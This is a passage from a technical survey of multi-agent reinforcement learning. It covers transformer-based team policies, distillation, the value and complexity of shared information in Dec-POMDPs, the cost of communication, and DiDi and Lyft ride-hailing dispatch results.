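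Zhao and colleagues argue that, in the payoff table, the −100 lowers the probability of B under the present consensus vector but not under a different one. Training can then move the network towards a vector under which both agents play B. But the version they built still draws the two agents' actions independently in any one situation, so it cannot represent the junction policy, which MAT can. Independent draws also lead to many penalties during exploration. If each agent tries B on a third of the trials, the pair plays B–B on one trial in nine and gets −100 on two in nine. A MAT team can learn to follow every B with another B. Zhao and colleagues left random consensus vectors for later work because random vectors make training less stable.

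### What the benchmarks show about information

Wen and colleagues tested MAT on 15 combat tasks from StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. They compared it with MAPPO, a CTDE version of PPO with a central critic and one policy network shared by all the agents, and with their own variant MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's encoder but gives each agent a decentralised policy. The table gives percentage win rates for five of the harder tasks and the average over all 15.

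| Task | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| Average of 15 tasks | 98.6 | 94.8 | 92.7 |

On average, MAT beats MAPPO by about six points, and MAT-Dec, which needs no central controller at execution, beats it by about two. The other four points come from the full MAT's use of other agents' observations and choices, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Some results are also noisy, with MAPPO's win rate on one task having a standard deviation of more than 26 points.

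Other design choices matter far more on some tasks. With 25 marines a side, HAPPO, which trains a separate network for each agent, won 0.6% of the games, while MAPPO, whose marines share one network, won all of them. Neither has a central controller at execution. Wen and colleagues explain that a network shared by 25 identical marines gets 25 times as many training examples.

MAT also did well when the number of agents changed, which matters to an operator whose fleet varies from hour to hour. After pretraining on eight smaller or simpler tasks, then training on a tenth of the usual number of examples from the new task, it won 71% of the games with 27 marines against 30. MAPPO won 27% after the same training, and a MAT trained only on those new examples won almost none. On six tasks with a simulated running robot, each with one joint disabled, the pretrained MAT again beat the pretrained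 MAPPO after training on a tenth of the examples.

Daniel and colleagues compared MAT and MAPPO again on 21 tasks with ten random seeds each. The tasks were in a simulated warehouse, a food-gathering game and a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft challenge. MAT had the higher average on 14 tasks, MAPPO on six, and they tied on one. MAT led by a wide margin on some tasks, scoring 0.955 against MAPPO's 0.620 when three agents had to collect five items on a large grid. But on a ten-unit task from a newer StarCraft set, MAPPO was ahead by 1.770 to 1.635, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On the task with 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, where Wen and colleagues had found a gap of 12 points, the two methods were level.

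An ablation by Matsunaga and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Unlike MAPPO, ACPO gives each agent the probabilities of the earlier agents' choices as an extra input, and its training algorithm uses them to calculate each agent's advantage. When they kept the extra input but removed the new advantage calculation, the method performed about as well as MAPPO, so the gain came from the change in training and not from the extra input alone. The full method's lead over MAPPO in a simulated warehouse grew with the number of robots and was widest with 8 and 12. On the StarCraft tasks the lead was smaller, and QMIX, an older method that combines the agents' separate values into one, remained ahead on two of five tasks.

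Sequential choice can still be essential. Formanek and colleagues designed a maze in which two agents each pick a colour, with no way to agree beforehand, and must then reach different goals. Oryx, which learns from recorded data, scored 0.99 out of 1 with one dataset and 0.94 with another. It scored 0 on both without sequential action choice, and about 0.6 without memory. A single tie can matter this much when everything afterwards depends on it, although removing Oryx's method for staying close to the recorded data also brought the score to 0.

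The evidence for Sable is broader. *Sable* reports tests in six environments and finds that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones. Formanek and colleagues tested Oryx, its offline successor, with up to 50 agents in a game where agents must connect points without blocking one another, and on more than 65 datasets from other benchmarks. Oryx matched or beat the best earlier results on over 80% of those datasets.

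CMAT's tests were smaller. Zhao and colleagues used three of the hardest StarCraft tasks, three simulated robots with six or eight agents that each control one joint, and three Google Research Football drills, with five random seeds for each. They compared CMAT with MAT, a version of MAT that learns the order, HAPPO, MAPPO and Triple-BERT, a central method designed for ride-hailing. CMAT did best on most tasks, and on all nine after further fine-tuning. The fine-tuned runs start from an already trained CMAT, so part of their lead may come from extra training. Because of hardware limits, Zhao and colleagues also collected less experience in parallel for every method than the settings recommended for MAT, and they acknowledge that none may have reached its best.

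These games and simulated robots have at most about ten agents. Zhao and colleagues list testing on larger practical tasks as future work, and note that a central controller adds communication overhead and creates a single point of failure. The results don't show how much a city would gain by collecting all the information a simulator provides.

### Training a central teacher for local students

Researchers who prefer CTDE respond to methods like MAT and CMAT by proposing to use the central controller only in training. In this approach, called distillation, a teacher that sees everything learns a good joint policy, and each agent then learns to imitate its part from its own observations. Once deployed, the agents need no central computer or radio link, and a large network's running time is no longer a problem.

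Several recent methods work this way but differ in what the students learn. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the teacher and students together, so the central model doesn't have to be finished first. The students copy only the teacher's best action, not its whole value function, which is harder to reproduce. While gathering experience, the team sometimes follows the teacher's choice and sometimes the students'. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to recorded data, where the team cannot try new actions. A central teacher that sees every agent's observations learns to generate joint actions, then trains a separate policy for each agent. In *KD-MARL* (2026), the teachers are already decentralised MAPPO agents with a central critic. The method produces policies small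 enough for limited onboard computers but does not turn a central policy into local ones.

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two limits of distillation. One is that an agent may lack information the teacher uses. In the two-car example without a radio, the east car cannot tell whether the west car is there, so it cannot copy a teacher whose orders depend on that.

The other limit applies even when every agent sees everything, because the teacher's policy can link the agents' choices, while the students sample their actions independently. In the paper's three-agent example, 4, 3, 3 is a winning combination. If the teacher always plays 4, 3, 3, the students can copy it perfectly. If the teacher's first agent picks 3 or 4 with equal probability and the others adjust, the distilled team succeeds only half the time. Each student has learned how often to take each action,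 but not how to match its choice to the others'.

A teacher that follows a fixed rule avoids this, and so does a shared random number. So in principle, distillation need not reduce performance for a team that meets the full-sharing assumption. The students still need the full state when they act, as do the agents in the fully observable version of ACPO. Those agents also run copies of one another's policies, which takes computing time. The last of 100 agents runs 99 other policies before its own, and the team makes 4,950 such extra runs per decision, although Matsunaga and colleagues suggest training one network to predict all the other agents' actions at once.

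## What a team loses when information is missing, late or wrong

Agents that lack the full state when they act usually earn less reward than a central controller would. The loss depends on the problem. A team of two can lose a quarter of its reward when information is missing, while some teams of thousands lose almost nothing.

### More information cannot lower the best value

For a given problem, let $V_{\text{Dec}}$ be the highest expected return when each agent acts only on its own history, $V_{\text{MPOMDP}}$ the highest when the agents pool their observations, and $V_{\text{MMDP}}$ the highest when they all see the state. Then

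$$V_{\text{Dec}} \;\le\; V_{\text{MPOMDP}} \;\le\; V_{\text{MMDP}}.$$

Both inequalities hold because a better-informed team can copy a less-informed one. Agents that pool their observations can still follow the best local policies, with each agent using only its own observations. This achieves $V_{\text{Dec}}$, so the best pooled policy achieves at least that much. Similarly, a controller that sees the state and knows how likely each observation is in each state can sample observations and follow the best pooled policy on them. This achieves $V_{\text{MPOMDP}}$, and using the state directly may achieve more.

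The two rescuers with 80% reliable sensors earn 10 if they know the right door and an expected 6 if they pool their signals. If each can only follow its own sensor, they enter different doors 32% of the time. With a penalty of 5 for splitting up, their expected reward falls to 6 − 1.6 = 4.4.

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, extend the ordering to late information. They prove that a team whose members learn each other's observations $k$ steps late can do at least as well as one whose members learn them $k+1$ steps late. In a small problem they invented, two agents act twice, and after the first action there are four equally likely pairs of observations. Agents that pool their observations at once can choose the best joint action for each pair, which yields 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, or 3.1 on average. Agents that know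 only their own observations must compromise, and their best rule yields 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, or 2.75 on average.

The fully observable optimum is an upper bound on what a team can score with less information, so it helps in deciding whether to buy better sensors or radios. If local policies score 95 in a simulator and the fully observable optimum is 100, communication can add at most 5. The score of a trained central controller is not an upper bound, because training may have missed the best policy.

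The bound can also be far too optimistic, because a controller that sees everything never has to spend time finding things out. In a benchmark that Oliehoek and colleagues introduced, two firefighters protect a row of three houses. Each one can only look for flames at the house where it stands, and it sees them 20% of the time when nothing is burning and 80% of the time when the fire is strong. In the best three-step plan, one firefighter starts at the middle house to stop the fire from spreading. The other goes to house 3, stays if it sees flames and otherwise moves to house 1. It goes to house 3 partly to check for fire, which a controller that already knew every fire level would not need to do.

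### Two ambulances and two bits

A smaller example can be solved completely. Two ambulance crews each receive a private bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability. A 1 might mean that the crew's district expects a busy night. If both bits are 1, the crews should go to different stations so both districts have cover. Otherwise they should go to the same station. The team earns 10 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise.

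If both crews always go to station A, they are right in three of the four cases and earn 7.5 on average. No local rule does better. To see why, write 0 for station A and 1 for station B. Crew 1's rule consists of two numbers, $a_0$ and $a_1$, which are the stations it chooses when its bit is 0 and when it is 1. Crew 2's rule is $b_0$ and $b_1$. The crews go to different stations exactly when the sum of their choices is odd, so a perfect rule needs

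$$a_0+b_0 \text{ even},\quad a_0+b_1 \text{ even},\quad a_1+b_0 \text{ even},\quad a_1+b_1 \text{ odd}.$$

Adding the four sums gives $2(a_0+a_1+b_0+b_1)$, which is even. But the four conditions require three even sums and one odd sum, which would make the total odd, so they cannot all hold. Every rule therefore fails in at least one of the four cases and earns at most 7.5. Tossing coins does not help, even if the crews agree on a shared coin beforehand, because the coins only choose among rules that each earn at most 7.5.

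Now suppose crew 1 always goes to A and radios its bit to crew 2. Crew 2 goes to B if both bits are 1 and to A otherwise. The team is always right and earns 10, so the radioed bit adds 2.5 to its reward. The last column of the table shows what happens if the radio reverses the bit and crew 2 still trusts it.

| Crew 1's bit | Crew 2's bit | Stations should be | No message | Honest bit | Reversed bit, trusted |
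|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | the same | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | different | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |

The team earns 5, less than it would earn with no radio. This does not contradict the ordering of values, which compares the best policies for the information the agents really have. A team that knew about the fault would reverse the bit again and earn 10. The team loses reward because it follows a policy designed for a working radio. Something similar happened on a larger scale in 1992, when the London ambulance dispatch system acted on wrong data.

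If the radio reverses only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the messages, a team that trusts it earns $10 - 5\varepsilon$ on average. Trusting the radio is therefore better than ignoring it as long as fewer than half the messages are wrong.

The same formula covers messages that arrive late. Suppose crew 1's bit has a 10% chance of changing every minute, and the message is $k$ minutes old. The probability that it is out of date is $(1 - 0.8^k)/2$, so the team earns

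$$7.5 + 2.5 \times 0.8^k.$$

This comes to 9.5 after one minute, 8.3 after five and 7.8 after ten. An old message slowly loses value, but here it is never worse than no message, because the bit is always at least as likely to be unchanged as to have changed. If the bit usually changed between sending and arrival, an old message would do harm.

### How hard it is to plan with less information

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) measure how much harder planning becomes when information is missing. They study how hard it is to decide, given a model, a number of steps and a target, whether any policy's expected total reward reaches the target. The results for a single decision-maker come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), and Bernstein and colleagues added the one for teams.

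| Model | Complexity | What this means for exact planning |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Time polynomial in the size of the input |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory, but exponential time with known methods |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Certainly not polynomial time, and probably doubly exponential |

A NEXP-complete problem is among the hardest in the class NEXP. A computer can check a proposed solution to any problem in this class in exponential time, although finding a solution may take much longer.

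All three results measure the input as full tables. The tables list a probability for every combination of state, joint action and next state, a reward for every state and joint action, and, where the agents do not see the state, the probabilities of their observations. The results also assume fewer steps than states.

By this measure an MMDP is easy, because it is an MDP with joint actions. But its tables grow exponentially with the number of agents, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tables still takes exponential time in the number of agents. The ten traffic signals, with four settings each, have about a million joint actions. If each junction also has ten possible levels of traffic, there are $10^{10}$ states, so the reward table alone has about $10^{16}$ entries, and an eleventh signal makes it 40 times larger.

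A Dec-POMDP is hard to solve even with two agents, because each agent's policy must specify an action for every history it might observe. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts $h$ times has $2^h - 1$ histories, so it has $2^{2^h-1}$ deterministic policies. Two agents together have 16,384 joint policies for three steps, about a billion for four and $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ for five.

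Bernstein and colleagues prove the result with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover an $n$-by-$n$ floor so that all neighbouring tiles match and a particular tile lies in the top left corner. In the team version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same square, tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the corner. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they both follow the same correct tiling of the whole floor.

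For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, this game lasts about 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to specify more than a million tiles. A controller that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit together. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from splitting the information between the agents.

The general problem is no easier when the agents' combined observations determine the state, as the ambulance crews' do. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for three or more agents, and Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues report in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* that it also holds for two.

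Some special cases are easier. Becker and colleagues study two Mars rovers that work out of contact with each other. Neither affects the other's movements, but the value of their data depends on what both collect. Two readings of the same rock are worth little more than one, while photographs of its two sides may be worth more together than separately. To plan for one rover, their algorithm needs only the probability that the other completes each shared task, so it can find every policy of the first rover that could be a best response to some policy of the second. It then finds the second rover's best policy for each. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies more such cases and gives polynomial-time algorithms for some teams that only have to reach a goal.

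### Acting on what everyone knows

Many teams share some of their information, or share all of it late. The common-information approach treats such a team as a single controller that knows only what all the agents know. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) give each agent a private memory and access to a shared one, and imagine a coordinator that reads only the shared memory. The coordinator issues "prescriptions" rather than actions, because the best actions may depend on private information. A prescription is a rule such as "go to B if your own bit is 1, and otherwise to A".

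The coordinator's prescriptions depend only on the shared memory, so each agent can compute them itself and no actual coordinator is needed. In the same way, agents that observe the full state can each compute a central controller's joint action.

The ambulance crews with the late message fit this description. Both crews know the message, and each also knows its own present bit. If the message is 0, the coordinator sends both crews to A. If it is 1, the coordinator sends crew 1 to A and gives crew 2 the prescription above. By the same parity argument, no other rule earns more, as long as the message is right at least half the time.

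The approach also shortens the search. Each crew has four combinations of message and private bit, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, and the two crews have 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can plan for each message separately. Each crew then has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to check for each message and 32 for both messages. Nayyar and colleagues use the same numbers in their introductory example.

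When the team acts over many steps, the coordinator's problem becomes a POMDP. The coordinator keeps a belief about the hidden state, which includes the agents' private memories as well as the state of the world. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every team strategy has a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so standard POMDP methods can find the team's optimal strategy. The result covers teams that share everything after a fixed delay, share at regular intervals, share only their actions, or share nothing.

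The approach needs much more computation when agents keep information private for long. If each agent has two possible observations and two actions, a one-step delay gives the coordinator four possible prescriptions per agent. A two-step delay gives 16, a three-step delay 256 and a five-step delay more than four billion. Becker and colleagues describe the same growth in an earlier algorithm by Ooi and Wornell for teams that share every $K$ steps, where the number of states is doubly exponential in $K$. If the agents never share anything, the coordinator has to write each agent's entire policy in advance, which is the original Dec-POMDP problem. Frequent sharing therefore makes planning easier and also improves the result.

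### Paying for a message

Sharing everything at every step may also cost too much. Suppose each radio message costs the ambulance service $c$. If crew 1 always reports its bit, the team earns $10 - c$, which beats the 7.5 it earns without the radio as long as $c$ is below 2.5. Crew 1 can halve the average number of messages by reporting only when its bit is 1, because crew 2 can then treat silence as a 0. The team then earns $10 - c/2$ on average, which beats 7.5 as long as $c$ is below 5. If the radio stops working, crew 2 assumes that every bit is 0, both crews always go to A, and the team earns 7.5 again.

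Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, tested a similar idea with two simulated robots that try to meet on a four-by-four grid. The robots start in opposite corners and receive a larger reward the sooner they meet, provided they meet before a deadline. Each knows its own position but can learn the other's only through a message, which reduces the reward. Each move takes the robot where it intended to go with probability $q$.

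Finding the best policy would have taken too much computation even on this small grid, so Xuan and colleagues compared two simple strategies. In "no news is good news", the robots agree on a meeting point, and a robot sends a message only when a move has gone wrong. Both robots then know each other's positions and choose a new meeting point. In "silent commitment", the robots keep the original meeting point and correct their own mistakes without communicating.

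When messages carried no penalty, the strategy that used them did better. As the penalty rose, the strategy without messages became the better one, and this happened at a lower penalty when the robots moved reliably. At $q = 0.96$, both strategies earned between 87.6 and 89 at every penalty tested, so messages made little difference. At $q = 0.80$, rewards ranged from about 68 to 75, and messages remained worthwhile at higher penalties. A tight deadline favoured not communicating, because the robots had no time to carry out a new plan. Xuan and colleagues also point out that many messages are redundant if the robots communicate at every step.

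The channel may also limit how much the agents can send. Mostaani, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints*, compress each agent's observations according to their value to the task. Two different positions can share one code if they are about equally valuable to the team. On a meeting task with two agents, this method achieved nearly the same return as a central controller with perfect communication.

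Goldman and Zilberstein show that agents can achieve the best possible result by exchanging only their observations, without sending plans or intentions. They also find that allowing communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they study, because the penalty for sending a message may be so large that agents should never send one. The team then faces the original problem.

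### When local information is nearly enough

The two ambulances lose a quarter of their reward because each crew's right choice depends on one bit that the other crew holds. In a large fleet, the other agents may affect each agent only through averages, such as the share of cars in each district, and averages over many cars are predictable. If each of 100 cars is independently in the north of a city with probability one half, the share in the north typically differs from half by about five percentage points. With 10,000 cars, it differs by about half a percentage point.

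Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to design local policies. They start from a policy that takes in an agent's own state and the share of agents in each state. In an infinitely large population, these shares change in a completely predictable way, so an agent that knows the starting shares and the transition function can calculate them instead of measuring them. With $N$ agents, the loss against the best policy with full information is then at most of order

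$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of states an individual agent can be in and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of its actions. To cut this bound to a tenth, the team needs 100 times as many agents.

The conditions are strict. The agents must be identical, and they may affect one another only through the shares of agents in each state and taking each action. Rewards and transitions must change smoothly with those shares. The discount factor must also satisfy $\gamma S_P < 1$, where

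$$S_P = (1 + 2L_P) + L_Q(1 + L_P).$$

Here $L_P$ limits how strongly the shares affect an agent's transitions, and $L_Q$ limits how strongly they affect its policy. $S_P$ is the factor by which an error in the predicted shares can grow in one step, so the condition requires discounting to outweigh that growth. If both limits are 0.1, $S_P$ is 1.31 and $\gamma$ has to be below about 0.76. Rewards ten steps ahead then count for less than 7% of their value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_P$ would have to be below about 0.005 even if the policy ignored the shares. The guarantee therefore covers teams whose members barely influence one another's transitions, or teams that discount future rewards heavily.

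Mondal and colleagues tested the method on simulated firms that decide whether to invest in the quality of their products. The error fell as the number of firms grew and rose with the number of quality levels. They measured the error against a policy that uses the actual shares, because the optimum for many firms is too hard to compute. The test therefore shows the loss from predicting the shares instead of observing them, but not the total loss relative to the optimum.

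The model also assumes that random events affect each agent independently. The effects of a storm that hit every car at once would not average out, and agents relying on a prediction from that morning would have no information about it. Mondal and colleagues expect a proof to be difficult when agents influence some neighbours more than others, as traffic signals do.

*Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) relates the loss to the distance over which agents share information. In its model, each agent moves at most one unit of distance per step, and two agents affect each other's rewards only within a distance $\mathcal{R}$. Agents within a larger distance $\mathcal{V}$ of each other can communicate and pass information along a chain of neighbours. Each connected group acts as one controller but has no information about the other groups.

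Two agents in different groups are more than $\mathcal{V}$ apart. Even if they move straight towards each other, they cannot affect each other's rewards for the next $c$ steps, where $c$ is $(\mathcal{V}-\mathcal{R})/2$ rounded down. One of the policies that DeWeese and Qu propose uses this directly. Each group plans $c$ steps ahead as if the other groups did not exist, takes the first step and plans again. Its loss against the fully observable optimum is at most

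$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\,c+1}\,\tilde r,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the whole team can receive in one step. The bound shrinks exponentially as the communication distance grows. DeWeese and Qu also construct problems in which even the best policy for such groups loses at least $\tfrac12 \gamma^{c+2}\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$, so no method can guarantee a faster rate.

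The bound on the loss decays exponentially with communication range, but the decay can still be slow. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mathcal{R} = 1$, the team's return is at most $10\tilde r$, and the bound is $6.3\tilde r$ if agents can communicate over 21 units, $2.2\tilde r$ over 41 units and $0.8\tilde r$ over 61 units. Halving the bound takes about 14 extra units when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 138 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

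The model assumes that agents cannot change one another's movements, so a collision can incur a penalty but cannot block an agent's path. A follow-up, *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025), extends the main results to nearby agents that obstruct one another and to rewards that depend on a whole group being in position.

How useful these results are depends mainly on $\mathcal{R}$. Robots that only need to avoid colliding have a small $\mathcal{R}$, so a modest radio range may be enough. Two cars that could both be sent to the same rider affect each other from much further away. In the nine-kilometre road example, the cars were five kilometres apart and the east car still needed the west car's position.

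## Ride-hailing dispatch inside one company

A ride-hailing company comes closer to full sharing than most fleet operators. Riders enter their orders in its app, drivers' phones report where the cars are, and drivers get orders only from the company's software. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) models this kind of dispatch as an MMDP with one agent per car. Every agent has the full state, which consists of each car's position, speed, free seats and riders on board, the orders still waiting for a car, and the time. The agents share one reward based on the company's goals. Drivers may decline an order, but the company decides which drivers to offer it to.

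The remaining difficulty is the number of joint actions. The ride-hailing companies DiDi and Lyft dealt with it in much the same way. Their software learns the value of a free car at each place and time, uses these values to score possible driver-order pairs, and then picks the best combination of pairs.

### What a free car is worth

Sending the closest car to each rider can go badly wrong when few cars are free. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a downward spiral called the "wild goose chase". If the closest free car is far away, its driver takes longer to reach the rider, so each driver serves fewer riders an hour and even fewer cars are free. A trip also moves the car, so a driver who takes someone to a quiet suburb may wait there a long time for the next order, and the fare does not reflect that wait.

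Both companies therefore estimate a value $V(s)$ for a free driver at a given place and time, roughly what an average driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. In Azagirre and colleagues' example, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am. If one earns \$300 and the other \$150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is \$225.

The software learns these values with the same kind of update as Q-learning. After a driver at $s$ gets a trip that pays $r$, takes time $d$ and ends at $s'$, the new estimate is

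$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = V(s) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\bigr).$$

Suppose a suburb has a value of \$16 and a driver there gets a \$12 trip to a district worth \$20. With no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1, the suburb's value rises to \$17.60. A driver who gets no order for a few seconds earns nothing, which lowers the value slightly, so a district full of idle cars gradually loses value. Lyft's software updates its estimates continually. Over New Year in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the values climbed well above those of the week before and came back down a few days later.

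Azagirre and colleagues treat each driver as a learning agent, and all drivers share one value function. They write that treating the whole matching system as the agent would have been the most direct approach, but that the number of possible assignments made this too hard. A central controller still makes the decisions.

### Matching a whole batch at once

Lyft's software matches orders to drivers in batches. Suppose rider 1 orders a car when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away. A moment later, rider 2, who is five minutes from B and ten from A, orders one too. If the software has already sent B to rider 1, A has to drive to rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it considers both orders together, it sends A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, for a total of eight minutes. Collecting orders for longer gives better matches, but riders wait longer to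 find out whether they have a car. Lyft settled on a batch every few seconds.

Within a batch, each possible pair of a driver $i$ and an order $j$ gets a weight. Leaving out some details that differ between the companies, it is

$$w_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\bigl(r_j + \gamma^{d_j}\, V(s'_j) - V(s_i)\bigr),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the trip goes ahead, $r_j$ is the fare, $s'_j$ is the destination and $s_i$ is the driver's present position. The bracket is the advantage of the trip, or how much better off the driver is with it than an average free driver in the same place.

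The software then chooses the set of driver-order pairs with the largest total weight, giving each driver at most one order and each order at most one driver. This is a maximum-weight bipartite matching problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time roughly cubic in the number of drivers and orders. An exact search is possible, even though almost every car may interact with every other, because in this model cars affect one another within a batch only by competing for orders.

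To see what the values add, suppose a red car and a blue car are both free in a district where $V$ is \$30. One order pays \$18 and ends in a suburb worth \$16, so completing it gains the driver 18 + 16 − 30 = \$4. The other pays \$14 but ends in the city centre, worth \$36, for a gain of \$20. Each minute of pickup time makes a trip five percentage points less likely to go ahead.

| Pair | Pickup | Chance of going ahead | Expected fare | Weight |
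|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, suburb order | 1 min | 95% | \$17.10 | 3.80 |
| Red car, centre order | 3 min | 85% | \$11.90 | 17.00 |
| Blue car, suburb order | 5 min | 75% | \$13.50 | 3.00 |
| Blue car, centre order | 6 min | 70% | \$9.80 | 14.00 |

Matching the closest pair first would send the red car to the suburb order and the blue car to the centre order. This plan has a shorter total pickup time than the other plan (seven minutes against eight) and higher expected fares (\$26.90 against \$25.40), but a lower total weight (17.80 against 20.00). The software therefore sends the red car to the centre order, even though the suburb order is closer and has a higher fare, because the centre trip is worth more and the red car is more likely to complete it.

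If every trip were certain to go ahead, both plans would have a weight of 24, because the same two trips would take place and the same two cars would leave the district. With this formula, the learned values can change a match only if some cars or orders are left over or if the chance of completion differs from pair to pair, and in a real city both are usually true.

The formula also ignores crowding. If the software sends thirty cars to the airport in one batch, it assigns each the full value of a free car there, although the thirtieth will wait much longer for a rider than the first. That value falls once idle cars accumulate at the airport, but by then the drivers have already made the trip.

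### What DiDi and Lyft measured

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe the version that DiDi put into service. It solves the matching problem every two seconds and updates the values every ten. It discards pairs that are unlikely to result in a completed trip, and adjusts the cut-off from live results. It also adds a penalty for things like long pickups. The fare, the change in value and the penalty are put on a common scale so that engineers can set the weight of each. The table of values starts at zero and takes time to fill, so the fare's weight falls as the day goes on. In one city, the best setting the engineers found lowered it from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end.

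DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between the new algorithm and its standard one, which did not look ahead.

| City | Population | Driver income | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | High | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | Medium | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | Low | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | Low | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by number of calls | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

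Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that cars and orders in small cities are so sparse that a rule without foresight does about as well. The two small cities supplied only about 5% of the calls, so the figures for those cities are also the least certain.

In December 2021 the algorithm became the main dispatch method in one large international city. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with others before and after the launch, and estimate a gain of 5.35% in a major performance metric that they do not name. This comparison is weaker evidence than the switching test, because holidays and seasons also affect such metrics.

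Lyft launched its version in all its regions in late 2021, after a month of similar tests. It switched whole regions between the old and new algorithms because dividing users into two groups would have distorted the comparison. Cars that the new algorithm moved to better places would also have changed waiting times for the group using the old one. After each switch, most metrics took two to three hours to settle, because the algorithm can move a car only by giving it a trip in the right direction, so Lyft needed test periods of more than four hours. DiDi's three-hour periods may have been too short to show the full effect.

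Under the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues estimate that the algorithm adds millions of rides and more than \$30 million in revenue a year. Lyft handles hundreds of millions of rides a year, so the increase in rides is probably around 1% or 2%, close to DiDi's gain in income.

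Neither company's test measured the benefit of full information, because the old algorithms also had every order and every position. The gains come from looking further ahead with the same information, and Lyft's came over an algorithm it had refined for years.

### A single agent for ten minutes

DiDi has since tried treating the dispatch system itself as the agent, on a small scale. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains one controller with PPO for an area of about 30 square kilometres over ten minutes. Every two seconds, a neural network picks one driver-order pair at a time, taking its earlier picks into account as MAT does, until it runs out of pairs or signals that the rest should wait. Waiting can help because a rider may do better with a driver who becomes free half a mile away in a few seconds than with one who is three miles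 away now. DiDi already used a separate model to predict the best moment to match.

Yue and colleagues compared the controller with that deployed policy in a simulator that replays real trips from 2023. In nine tests with more orders than drivers, the controller raised driver income by 0.9% to 5.8%. In three tests with roughly equal numbers of orders and drivers, it raised the share of completed orders from 77–79% to 84–87%, while pickup distances changed little. When they removed the network's ability to hold driver-order pairs back, it did about as well as ordinary Hungarian matching, so most of the benefit came from deciding when not to match. They planned to use the method in selected areas, with twelve trained models for different mixes of cars and orders.

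### One network for the whole fleet

In Triple-BERT, Zhao and Li apply a single controller to a much larger fleet, with 1,000 simulated drivers in the standard setting. Each open order can go to any one driver or to none, and no driver can be given two orders, so ten open orders allow about $10^{30}$ joint actions. In their Manhattan data, up to about 200 orders can be open in one step, which allows more than $10^{580}$.

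To match drivers with orders, a BERT network, a type of transformer, takes in a description of every driver and open order and relates them all to one another. Running a large network on each driver-order pair would be slow, so the method computes one short vector for each driver and one for each order, then multiplies them to get a score for each pair. With 1,000 drivers and 200 orders, this takes 1,200 vectors instead of 200,000 runs of a network. The method then converts each driver's scores into probabilities $P_{ij}$, one for each order and one for taking no order.

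The central assumption is that the probability of a joint action increases with the product of its drivers' probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = z\Bigl(\prod_{(i,j) \in a} P_{ij}\Bigr), \quad z \text{ increasing}.$$

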